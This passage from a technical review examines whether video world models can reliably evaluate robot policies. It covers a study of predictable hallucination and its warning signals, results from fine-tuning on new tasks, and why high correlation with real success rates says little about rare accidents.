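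They recommend testing with the policies that collected the data, fixed policies of varying strength, policies that behave differently from the data, and policies optimised inside the model. If a benchmark needs a single score, they suggest setting it to zero for any model that fails on action control, outcomes or ranking, however good its video is. Their example thresholds, which they call illustrative, allow an average error of 0.15 in predicted success probabilities. That would be far too loose for safety, since a model could meet it and still miss every accident if accidents happen in 1% of trials.

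### Where general models fail, and whether one can foresee it

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied failures in a 350-million-parameter video model that they trained on 200 simulated control tasks, with ten more held out. They defined hallucination as output that looks plausible but departs from reality, and found three forms of it. The encoder and decoder may replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, such as by drawing a new maze with an old maze's walls. The dynamics network may ignore the action. Over several steps, the model may predict impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

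All three were concentrated where training data were sparse, so Hansen and Wang looked for warning signs that need no labels. One is the round-trip error. The model decodes a predicted latent state $\hat{z}$ into an image, encodes the image again, and compares the result with the original:

$$u_r = \left\|\hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z}))\right\|.$$

The second sign is how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of generation, and the third is how much predictions differ when only the random seed changes. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signs, so the researchers divided each by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign's rank correlation with the quality of the predicted video had an absolute value of about 0.80.

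The researchers could also prevent some of the failures by sampling every task equally during further training. The 20 largest tasks had supplied 26% of the training frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Equal sampling improved all three warning signs and made the model more responsive to actions.

On the ten new tasks, the pretrained model's videos were much worse than a still copy of the last frame. The researchers then trained it further on 50 recordings per task from different sources. The table gives video quality relative to the still frame, in decibels, and planning success from 0 to 1, where random actions score 0.118.

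| Further training on the new tasks | Video quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions, dynamics network only | −11.3 | not given |
| Random actions, whole model | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to raise the round-trip error, whole model | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions, whole model | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play, whole model | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Training only the dynamics network barely helped because the old encoder could not represent the new scenes. Training the whole model on random actions greatly improved its videos but lowered its planning score, although each score averages only three episodes per task. This is again the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described. Collecting training data from the situations that the model handled worst gave about 90% of the planning score reached with expert data, and it did not require an expert.

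Encoders that other groups had trained on much larger video collections reconstructed the new tasks about as well as the old ones. This supports using general models, at least for representing unfamiliar scenes.

The link between sparse data and hallucination is a problem for safety checks, because careful robots record few accidents. A filter could use the warning signs to identify such predictions as doubtful and refuse the action. However, Hansen and Wang tested the signs on sequences of 24 frames, less than two seconds of video, and against error averaged over the whole image. That average may barely change if the model mispredicts a tipped bowl that occupies only a few pixels. The signs may also be less reliable over longer episodes, since Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can stay low while errors build up. Better data coverage would not help with a hazard that the camera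 can't see, such as the temperature of the wax in Kim and colleagues' test. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their results extend to real robots or larger models.

*MEND* (2026) looks for errors in individual patches of the image, which suits small hazards better. It can save doubtful predictions for later training or correct them at once by moving suspicious patches towards states that look valid. Immediate correction could be risky in a safety check, because a rare but real accident might also look invalid and be removed from the prediction.

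### Average success and rare accidents

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is good evidence that a simulator can help choose between policies like those tested, but almost no evidence that it predicts rare accidents. Suppose eight policies succeed in 20%, 30% and so on up to 90% of real trials, and each causes an accident in at most 1%. A simulator that shows every accident as a success, and is otherwise perfect, overestimates each success rate by at most one percentage point. The correlation is still above 0.999, although the simulator never shows an accident.

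Ranking policies by success can also give a different order than ranking them by safety. A robot that drives faster may collect more dust and tip more bowls, so the policy that a simulator correctly ranks as most successful may be the most dangerous.

Counting accidents separately is better but takes many trials. If a policy has no accidents in $n$ independent trials, its accident rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If 1,600 real trials were split equally among eight policies, each would get 200, and 200 trials without an accident would only show that the rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accident-free trials per policy.

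A simulator can easily run 3,000 episodes, but they measure the accident rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real one. If the model never generates a certain kind of accident, running more episodes will not reveal it. Confirming that the two rates agree requires data on real accidents, which brings back the expense and danger that the simulator was supposed to avoid. Agreement is doubtful for video models, because many accidents involve contact between objects, which these models simulate poorly. Choromanski and colleagues show an example in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another one. The model may also show an unfamiliar action succeeding when it would really fail, which is more dangerous in a safety check than the opposite error.

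General simulators have one clear advantage over models trained for a single task. When the owner adds a rule about the water bowl, a general simulator may already show the bowl, so the owner only needs a judge that can recognise a spill in the video. But the judge also makes errors. In Tabbara and colleagues' test, the best of eleven vision-language models recognised 56% of failures, so even a perfect video model with such a judge would miss almost half of them.

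Simulator errors are less of a problem for finding a policy's failures than for certifying that it has none. Engineers can stage each predicted accident with props, as Choromanski and colleagues did, and discard the false alarms. To estimate how many accidents the simulator misses, they would also have to stage a random sample of the scenes it predicts to be safe.
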